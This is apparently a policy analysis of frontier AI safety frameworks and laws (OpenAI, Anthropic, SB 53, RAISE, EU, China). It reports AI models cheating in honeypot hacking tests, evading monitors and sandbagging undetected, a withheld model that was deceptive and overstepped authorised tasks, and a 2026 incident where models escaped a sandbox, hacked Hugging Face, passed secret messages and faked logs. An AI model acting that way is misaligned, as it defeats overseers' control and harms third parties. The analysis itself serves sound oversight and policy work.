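OpenAI wrote in 2025 that if a model reached this level, it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) treats this as a commitment to pause. OpenAI paused only some of its work. After the Hugging Face breach, it stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks. On 7 August it decided that Astra might have Critical abilities and began requiring monitoring whenever anyone used the model with tools, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development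 in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It held back its largest training run until 28 August but continued smaller work under stricter controls.

By the time OpenAI made its finding, it had already put in place safeguards that it considered adequate, so its promise to halt had little practical effect. Acting on a suspicion was better than waiting for proof, and the sequence may well fit the wording of the promise. But the 2025 framework contains no Critical standard, so OpenAI wrote the requirement during the same weeks in which it was trying to meet it. Its announcement of the finding described the safeguards at some length without stating a separate standard that they had to meet.

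OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. The model refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. An 8.5 per cent failure rate would be worrying if refusals were the only protection, because an attacker with ten independent attempts would get through at least once about 59 per cent of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also uses classifiers to look for signs of abuse and applies stricter rules to accounts it considers risky. It at first limited the most advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow.

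OpenAI relied on the model's conduct and on monitoring to guard against misalignment. It built "honeypot" tests, in which a model faces a very hard hacking exercise and could cheat by attacking the systems around it. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but it does not prove that Astra would never cheat. Even 300 tests without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of about 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, and people will give a widely used model many more than 300 chances to cheat. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests and in real use.

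OpenAI also compared the two models on more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks, where Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, rejects conclusions about alignment drawn from such counts on everyday tasks, whether OpenAI or Anthropic draws them. The objection is right that a model that rarely oversteps in routine work may still behave badly when more is at stake. It goes a little too far if it means that the counts are worthless, since frequent overstepping in routine work is unlikely to give way to better behaviour at higher stakes.

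The second layer is monitoring by automated systems, which read Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. OpenAI estimated in August that the monitoring it used during development added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covered. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release on 3 September, reports a change that makes monitoring less dependable in one respect: Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitors, it could underperform on tests without detection and sometimes got past the monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI notes that these findings come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety rules less often overall.

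OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but gave no figure for the remaining risk. It had much better evidence that Astra was dangerous than that the safeguards were good enough. It could show the danger with a handful of working attacks, but whether the safeguards are good enough depends on attacks nobody has thought of yet and on how the model behaves in untested situations.

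### When other developers do less

The risk to the public also depends on what other developers release, and OpenAI accounts for this in two ways. Its Safety Advisory Group considers other companies' releases when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI may also adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in the same area without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer.

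The last condition sets a minimum level of protection, but that minimum depends on the least careful company. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 per cent of dangerous requests and a competitor's stop 50. The condition would permit OpenAI to drop to 60. The condition about overall risk ought to prevent this, but it becomes easier to meet as the world gets more dangerous, because one more weakly protected model adds little risk when criminals already have one. The last condition has a reasonable purpose, since strict limits on one company's customers do little good if attackers go elsewhere. But the same model, with the same safeguards, could fail OpenAI's test one year and pass it the next because of something another company did.

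Anthropic dealt with the same problem in February 2026 by giving up its commitment to keep the risk from its own models acceptable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, interpret that commitment as an implied promise to pause. From the policy's second version, a footnote made an exception to this promise, allowing Anthropic to lower its protections if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures.

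Version 3.0 dropped the language that implied a pause. Anthropic will maintain some protections whatever others do, including those it already had against chemical and biological weapons. It moved more demanding measures, such as security that could stop a state from stealing a model's weights, into its recommendations for the industry. It also dropped its commitment that, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, it would write an "affirmative case" that it had reduced risks to an acceptable level. Its recommendations instead ask developers for a "strong argument" about catastrophic risk at certain thresholds.

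Anthropic's main reason is that the risk depends on all frontier developers, and it expects that if it fell behind the others, it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also has practical reasons. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, has judged that security against top-priority operations by the most capable states is not currently possible, so a company couldn't keep a promise to achieve it alone. Williams and Freund report that the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because the declaration could trigger very costly measures or a pause. That incentive would distort the decision process near its start, where an ambiguous test result leaves the most room for wishful thinking.

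Anthropic has replaced the old promise with a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. If it decides to go ahead partly because its model adds little to the existing risk, the report must be approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have brought public criticism and perhaps attention from regulators, while a worrying Risk Report probably won't. They also fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and they object that Anthropic still largely assesses itself. But they think a company should be honest about its limits rather than leave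 in place a promise it won't honour. They also welcome that Risk Reports explain the reasoning behind a release and cover some models that only Anthropic's staff use.

The honesty is an improvement, but it makes N harder to infer from F. Under the old policy, at least as most people understood it, Anthropic could not release a model if it found the risk unacceptable. Under the new one, it can make that finding, publish it and release the model while still following its framework.

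Anthropic's response to OpenAI's announcement of its pause in August gave an early indication of how the reports work in practice. Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report and said it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic may have been right, but its response also shows that a report intended to let it admit to high risk can equally be used to argue for carrying on.

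Williams and Freund add that if no company can solve the problem alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation. The frontier companies have moved somewhat in this direction. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that they had signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and OpenAI says it wants to work with Congress on mandatory national rules based on what models can do. A legal minimum would remove much of the reason for a competitor clause, at least among the companies the law covers.

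### OpenAI's move towards safety cases

With thresholds, a company may release a model unless its tests find a problem. A safety case instead requires the developer to argue that the system is acceptably safe. The absence of problems in testing is only one premise of that argument. The developer must also explain why the tests would have found a problem if there had been one, and models' awareness of testing casts doubt on that premise.

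In September 2026, OpenAI proposed documentation for frontier training runs, which it says would ideally amount to a safety case. It calls this an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make a safety case for an AI model as rigorous as one in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unpredicted behaviour. Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaves.

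The choice of training runs reflects what OpenAI learned that summer. A test just before release comes too late if the model can already do harm inside the company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that by November, models and their safeguards had to pass one review before moving from research to use by employees and another before release to the public. OpenAI therefore now judges residual risk several times for each model.

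One weakness of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want the project to go ahead, and a long, well-organised argument can persuade its writers as much as anyone else. Outside reviewers help. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, describes a pilot in which four organisations, including METR, assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The pilot includes rules on conflicts of interest and on when the assessors may publish.

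A safety case does not settle how much risk is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean only that a system poses no unacceptable risk, which leaves open what counts as unacceptable. A safety case also supports only its main claim, so even a perfect argument that a model will not contribute to thousands of deaths would not rule out smaller harms.

### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

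OpenAI planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it. Saachi Jain, who oversees safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI confirmed in November that it had held the model back because it needed more time to meet safety standards.

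OpenAI seems to have held back GPT-6 Astra's successor because of its behaviour. Dangerous skill alone can't explain the decision, since OpenAI had released Astra at the Critical level less than four weeks earlier. An assistant that claims to have checked a company's accounts when it hasn't, or deletes files that nobody asked it to touch, does far less harm than the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition. If OpenAI holds back models for behaviour like this, it is applying a wider concept of safety than the Preparedness Framework does.

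Concern about catastrophe alone could also explain the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. When a model can break into well-defended systems, staying within authorised tasks is one of the main protections against catastrophe. OpenAI listed unauthorised actions by GPT-6 Astra as one of two routes to severe cyber harm.

I find the wider reading somewhat more likely, because OpenAI described the problem as a failure to meet its alignment standards rather than as an excessive risk of severe harm.

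A clearer test would be a case where OpenAI delayed a model for responding badly to suicidal teenagers, even though the model was below every capability threshold. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports better results than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on self-harm and eating disorders among users under 18. But this comparison doesn't show how bad a score would have to be to stop a release.

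## How laws define catastrophic and systemic risk

The laboratories chose the harms in their frameworks themselves. Since 1 January 2026 the largest of them have also had to work with California's definition of "catastrophic risk", which SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, sets for the frameworks it requires. New York and Illinois have followed California's lead. The European Union regulates a much wider category, "systemic risk".

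### SB 53's definition, clause by clause

Under the act, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, a catastrophic risk has to be "foreseeable and material", but the act doesn't define either word or give a probability. A one-in-ten chance of killing 60 people is surely material and a one-in-a-trillion chance surely isn't, but the developer has to judge the cases in between, and a court may one day have to review that judgement. The definition excludes disasters that nobody could have foreseen. That is a fair limit on what the law can require of a company, but it means a developer could manage every catastrophic risk in the legal sense and still cause a catastrophe.

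The developer's work on the model must also "materially contribute" to the harm. The model need not be the main cause, so giving one decisive piece of advice to a terrorist who does everything else alone could be enough. The clause covers storing a model as well as building, using and releasing it, so it includes the risk that someone steals an unreleased model from the company's servers.

The harm must involve either more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage and losses. Deaths and serious injuries count together, so severe burns to 51 people would qualify even if all of them survived. Property can be intangible, but a fall in the value of shares doesn't count. If an attack did $200 million of damage to a company's systems and reduced its market value by $5 billion, only the $200 million would count.

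All of this harm must arise from a single incident, a term the act does not define. The threshold therefore depends on how concentrated the harm is as well as how large. A poisoning that injures 60 people is a single incident, but 60 poisonings in 60 towns, by strangers who asked the same model for the same advice, presumably are not.

The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

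The definition covers helping someone make a weapon, but it covers hacking only when the model acts without "meaningful" human supervision. A model that coaches a novice through growing a pathogen is therefore covered even though the novice does all the work, while a model that coaches a criminal through breaking into a power company is not, because the criminal is in charge. Much depends on how courts interpret "meaningful". Someone who names a target and leaves the model to work overnight has hardly supervised it, and a court might well treat the attack that follows as unsupervised. It is harder to say whether checking on the model every hour would count as meaningful supervision.

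The list of crimes is short and mostly leaves out accidents. If an AI system running a chemical plant carelessly vented a toxic gas, the gas would not be a weapon, and carelessness generally isn't murder. Only the third kind of conduct, evading control, could then cover the accident. This could turn out to be the widest of the three, because the act doesn't define evading control.

Three exclusions narrow the definition further. The first removes risks from information publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). A developer could argue that a weapons recipe is public if every fact in it is in some library. The obvious reply is that the dangerous part is finding the facts, putting them in order and correcting the novice's mistakes. The second exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal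 government, which would include much military use. The third covers harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

The conditions are cumulative. With ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", a risk is catastrophic under SB 53 only if:

foreseeable and material ∧ material contribution ∧ (more than 50 casualties ∨ more than $1 billion) ∧ single incident ∧ (weapons help ∨ unsupervised cyberattack or crime ∨ evasion of control) ∧ no exclusion

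A risk must meet all the joined conditions to fall under the law, however severe it is. Suppose a gang uses a model to plan and carry out an attack on a hospital network, and 200 patients die. The risk was foreseeable, the model contributed, and a single incident caused four times the threshold number of deaths. But the gang directed the model throughout and built no weapon of the listed kinds, and the model did what its users told it to. The attack therefore seems to fall outside the definition, unless a court decides that a model has evaded its developer's control when users trick it into bypassing its safeguards.

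### Who has to comply

SB 53 applies only to frontier models, which it defines as foundation models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. Every company that trains such a model must publish a short report with each release, covering basics such as the model's languages and intended uses. Only "large" frontier developers have to write a framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. A developer is large if it and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

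These limits are separate from the definition of catastrophic risk. A model trained with a tenth of the computing power might still give excellent advice on making nerve gas, but California would not require a framework from its developer. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that more legislation may then be needed.

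From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, which determine the companies the law covers. "Catastrophic risk" isn't on that list, and no official has a standing duty to review whether its definition covers the right harms.

The act has a second, slightly wider definition for whistleblowers, which covers any foundation model. A safety employee at a frontier developer can therefore report a catastrophic danger from one of the company's smaller models, even though the company's framework doesn't have to address that model.

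### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had proposed a stricter bill the year before. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers to take reasonable care, build in the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The term covered harms from weapons, cyberattacks and crimes by lightly supervised models, as well as "other grave harms" to public safety of comparable severity, which could have included kinds of disaster the bill didn't list.

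Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis, quotes his reasons. He thought a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. But he agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

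Newsom's first objection to SB 1047 applies at least as strongly to SB 53, which keeps the 10^26 threshold and adds a revenue test for the main duties. SB 53 doesn't address his second objection either, which concerns harms well below catastrophe, such as those to individuals from critical decisions about loans or medical care. He still signed SB 53, which suggests he cared more about how heavy SB 1047's duties were than about its scope.

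After the veto, Newsom appointed a working group of experts, which reported in June 2025. It advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people already face from older technology such as search engines. The committee's staff used this reasoning to justify the three kinds of conduct. They wrote that a search engine can lead someone to articles about deadly pathogens, while a frontier model can combine the information and guide the person through making a pathogen.

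The definition kept narrowing as the bill went through the Assembly. *SB 53* (2025), prepared by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 16 July, gives the definition as it stood that month, so the wording can be compared at three stages.

| | SB 1047, August 2024 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People harmed | "Mass casualties", no number | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | More than 50 killed or seriously injured |
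| Financial harm | At least $500 million | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion, not counting share values |
| Span of the harm | No general limit; a series of cyberattacks could count | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks | On critical infrastructure, by the model or with its precise instructions | Any that the model conducts or assists | Only with no meaningful human oversight |
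| Other crimes | Any that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Extortion, theft, serious or violent felonies | Murder, assault, extortion, theft |
| Unlisted grave harms | Included | Not included | Not included |

The casualty threshold fell, but almost every other part of the definition became narrower. The enacted law covers sixty deaths from a chemical weapon, which the July version did not. It probably no longer covers six hundred deaths from a cyberattack that a person ran with a model's help, although the July version would have. Removing the words "scheme, or course of conduct" may matter as much. If an AI agent stole $10,000 from each of 200,000 pensioners over a year, the $2 billion theft would plainly be a course of conduct but hardly a single incident.

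The September analysis says the amendments were meant to address opponents' concerns. The amendments also removed the independent audits due to begin in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and took away the Attorney General's power to adjust, through regulation, which developers the law covers.

Anthropic supported SB 53. It told the committee that the bill relied on disclosure, where SB 1047 had relied on "prescriptive technical mandates", and would turn practices several laboratories already followed into legal duties. It argued that without the bill, laboratories might cut back their safety and disclosure work to compete. It also thought smaller companies were less likely to build powerful models and should not carry unnecessary burdens.

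The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it further. They argued that the law should be based on the risk a model poses rather than the size of its developer, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small firm with a very capable model. They also wanted developers not to be responsible for models that unrelated companies had substantially modified, and worried that criminals or foreign governments might obtain the risk summaries developers send to the state.

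The argument about size is a good one, because a company's revenue doesn't affect how many people its model could help to kill. Newsom's own working group had also cautioned against thresholds based on the developer. But the groups making the argument also wanted lighter duties, so it may have been partly tactical. Anthropic replied that small companies rarely build the most dangerous models. That was reasonable in 2025, but it gets weaker as training becomes more efficient, a trend the committee's staff also expected.

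### Disclosure and a company's own promises

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company approaches ten matters, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights, and the risks of using its models internally. The law doesn't specify where any threshold should be, set a maximum probability of disaster, or forbid a company to release a model that fails the company's own tests. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill as simply requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

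A developer must follow the framework it publishes, and it may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, although the act excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. This makes a published framework more binding than a voluntary promise, but it also gives developers a reason to be vague. A company that commits to stop training at a definite point risks a penalty if it continues, but it would risk very little by committing only to "consider appropriate measures". A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

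The July text was stricter about the release decisions described above. A developer that released a model posing a catastrophic risk would have had to publish its reasons for releasing it. The enacted law requires summaries of the assessments and their results, but not those reasons.

So complying with SB 53 (F, in the earlier notation) doesn't guarantee that a company avoids catastrophe (N), and the legislature never suggested it would. In its findings, the legislature describes the law's aim as more transparency and adds that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care.

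There is a decent case for laws that stop at disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a dilemma in which lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act too early and may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. On this view, SB 53 is meant to gather evidence for later laws. Companies know the most about their models, so the state trusts them to design the precautions, requires them to disclose what they find, and checks on them.

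But the state will gather evidence mainly about the risks that fit the definition. After five years, officials might have extensive evidence about biological weapons and almost none about harms that build up slowly across millions of users. They could easily mistake that lack of evidence for a sign that the slower harms are minor.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out stricter than SB 53 and ended up nearly the same (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 on condition that legislators would amend it. The original barred large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damages. It also required a yearly independent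 audit.

The amended version, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, drops both the ban and the audit. Its definition of catastrophic risk, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), matches California's almost word for word, including the single-incident requirement, the three kinds of conduct and the exclusions. As in California, the casualty threshold fell to more than 50 people while the duties became lighter. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

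The remaining differences are mostly administrative, and a few make New York's law stronger. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each matter in its framework, while California requires only a description of its approach. New York also sets a shorter deadline for incident reports. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules, and from 2028 its annual report must include any changes to the law it recommends. These could include changes to the definition of catastrophic risk, which California's annual review does not cover. But Cooley points out that the amendment removed the original's protections for whistleblowers.

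Illinois brought back the audit with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that legislators modelled the act on the California and New York laws. It requires large AI companies to have frameworks for reducing risk and undergo independent audits every year, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). An auditor can tell the public whether a company did what it promised, but an audit won't strengthen a promise that was too weak.

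### Systemic risk in the European Union

The EU's AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition doesn't require a minimum number of deaths, a single incident or a model behaviour from a fixed list.

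The Act also covers more models. Its threshold of 10^25 training operations is a tenth of California's, and it is only a default. According to the Californian working group, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, European regulators can also consider a model's size, its measured abilities and its reach, such as whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert them to models that don't meet the numerical criteria. Reach matters a great deal when the harm to each person is small. For example, a chatbot that gives slightly bad medical advice does more damage with 500 million users than with 500, however much computation its training took.

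The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they meet the Act's requirements, sets out a procedure for applying the definition. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. SB 53 has counterparts to all of these except harmful manipulation.

The signatory must then list further risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, and decide which are systemic. The Code suggests candidates including risks to mental health, privacy, non-discrimination, the environment and democratic processes. Companies should consider whether a risk grows with a model's abilities or its number of users, whether it spreads quickly or sets off further harm, and whether it can be reversed. Slow, repairable harms are less likely to qualify, but the Code doesn't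 exclude them outright, whereas OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does.

Developers in Europe also have to do more than publish, because the Act requires them to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Signatories of the Code commit to proceeding with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. But the companies write the criteria for "acceptable" themselves, so the European rules, like the frameworks, leave open how much risk is tolerable.

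The practical effect of the wider definition depends on which risks companies find. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers the same four risk areas that the Code names, and it defines systemic risk using SB 53's figures. A company can have good reasons for concluding that its models pose no other systemic risks, especially since a small, old model may be enough for a biased hiring tool. But discrimination and damage to mental health are hard to measure with the tests that laboratories already run, so a developer's open-ended search for risks will tend to miss them.

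### The breadth of China's framework

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which standards officials issued in September 2024 and revised a year later, is broader still. It is guidance, and the legally binding rules are in separate regulations. The revised version covers flaws in the technology, such as bias and unreliable answers; dangers from its use, such as leaks of personal data and help with weapons; and wider effects on society, such as lost jobs, emotional dependence on human-like chatbots and loss of human control. It treats catastrophe as one danger among many and sets no minimum number of victims for the harms developers should address.

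This definition is much closer than SB 53's to H, the full set of harms that count, but its breadth has a drawback. The first version listed changes in people's attitudes to work, childbearing and education among the ways AI might upset the traditional social order. Many people would not call such changes harms, and a government that can treat any social change as a safety problem has a great deal of discretion. A legislature that wants a broader definition than California's has to either specify which harms it means or trust someone to choose them.

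### Federal proposals

Congress has passed no comparable law. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) counted dozens of bills by September 2026, some to regulate the industry and some to help it grow. The White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws, according to Cooley, and SB 53 itself provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that any bill would have to survive the veto of a president who prefers light regulation.

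The most detailed company proposals come from Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. In June 2026 Amodei argued that President Trump's executive order on AI should go further and make testing mandatory (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Anthropic's accompanying framework (2026) would require developers to test for a fixed set of catastrophic risks, show how they had reduced them, and answer to an agency with power to act on the results. Quartz (2026) lists four categories of risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that speeds up the development of AI. The government could block or delay a release. The rules would apply to companies that use more than 10^25 operations to train a model and have either more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in research spending.

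The June proposal would impose far stronger duties than SB 53, and its list of catastrophic risks is somewhat different. It adds automated AI research and names only biological weapons out of the four kinds of weapon in SB 53. It also includes cyberattacks, for which Anthropic's own framework has no separate threshold. Neither list includes job losses. Anthropic addressed those in a separate economic plan that included wage insurance and a larger social safety net, so it evidently regards AI's economic effects as a serious problem that calls for a different kind of law.

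Amodei returned to the subject in November with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Parekh's newsletter commentary *AI* (2026), its most novel idea is a legal "speed limit" on AI systems building their successors, and Anthropic already applies a 14-day version internally. Amodei suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He also wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testers, evaluators inside the laboratories, and government power to block risky training.

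The speed limit concerns automated research, the fourth category in the June list, and the loss of control that might follow from it. The rest of the plan seems to strengthen oversight of the same catastrophic risks. It would involve the government earlier, during training, but it doesn't appear to extend the law to discrimination, privacy or harm to individual users. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic.

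| Law or proposal | Harms covered | Who has to comply | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident involving one of three kinds of conduct | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Publish a framework and follow it |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended (from 2027) | Same as California | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Publish a detailed framework, follow it, and register with the state |
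| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society; four named risks and any others the developer identifies | Providers of models presumed to pose systemic risk above 10^25 operations, or that regulators designate | Assess and mitigate systemic risks |
| China, AI Safety Governance Framework | Technical flaws, harmful uses and wider social effects, with no minimum number of victims | Developers, service providers and users, as guidance | None by itself; separate regulations bind |
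| Anthropic's federal proposal, June 2026 | Biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, automated AI research | Developers of models above 10^25 operations with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending | Pass independent tests; the government could block or delay a release |

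## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident as a test of reporting rules

Besides publishing frameworks, frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services under SB 53 and "serious incidents" under the EU's AI Act. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, and lawyers still disagree about whether either law required OpenAI to report it.

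### The breach and its disclosure

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The test environment had no open internet access, and OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards to see their full abilities. Without being told to, some of the models escaped the environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for the test answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release, although GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

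The models ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also copied private test data into a public dataset. In its first account of the breach, OpenAI (2026) said the models had also used four accounts on four other services. Inside OpenAI, they gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected, and nobody has reported a death or an injury.

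Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, before anyone had traced it to OpenAI. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. The company connected the alarm to the intrusion the next day and announced the link on 21 July. On 26 August, OpenAI published a full technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, published an independent one.

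Earlier signs had appeared in May, when agents (copies of a model working on separate tasks) began leaving each other messages without permission during training. Late that month, an internal team noticed some of these messages and some forbidden internet access. OpenAI says the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant the messages were.

### California's four kinds of critical safety incident

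The first kind of incident in AGORA's text of SB 53 is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury. The breach injured nobody, so it can't be an incident of this kind, whatever happened to the weights.

The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The known damage to Hugging Face is far below the act's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

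The third is loss of control of a frontier model "causing death or bodily injury". The act doesn't define loss of control, but models that leave their test environment and attack another company are a clear example. The incident still doesn't qualify, because it didn't injure anyone. Under these three categories, a developer would have to report an escaped model that broke one person's wrist, but not one that did $900 million of damage to computer systems without hurting anyone.

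Only the fourth kind requires no actual harm. It covers a frontier model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) finds all of these conditions uncertain.

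They thought the models might have deceived OpenAI by trying to pass a test with stolen answers, or might simply have used every means available. When they wrote in July, outsiders didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reports for Mission Local that METR's investigation has since found that agents left each other secret messages. METR also found that they faked parts of their own activity logs, which is deception in any ordinary sense of the word.

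The act's wording on evaluations also may not exclude the breach. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* interprets the act as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit "this behavior", which most naturally means deceiving the developer. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking on set tasks, so Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably falls outside the exclusion. Some of the unauthorised messaging also took place during training runs, which weren't evaluations.

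The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in a model increase the possible consequences of its actions, and that an incident with limited financial harm and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties. But the act doesn't set a baseline for judging whether the risk has increased. If the baseline is what people believed beforehand, the breach probably qualifies. The models carried out a cyberattack without supervision and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the three kinds of conduct in the act's definition of catastrophic risk, and OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the world. If the breach must itself have made a catastrophe more likely, it probably doesn't qualify.

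The state interpreted the reporting rules narrowly. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson for the office later said that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is true, but the fourth category could cover this breach without covering every stolen password, and the case for including the breach is stronger now than in July.

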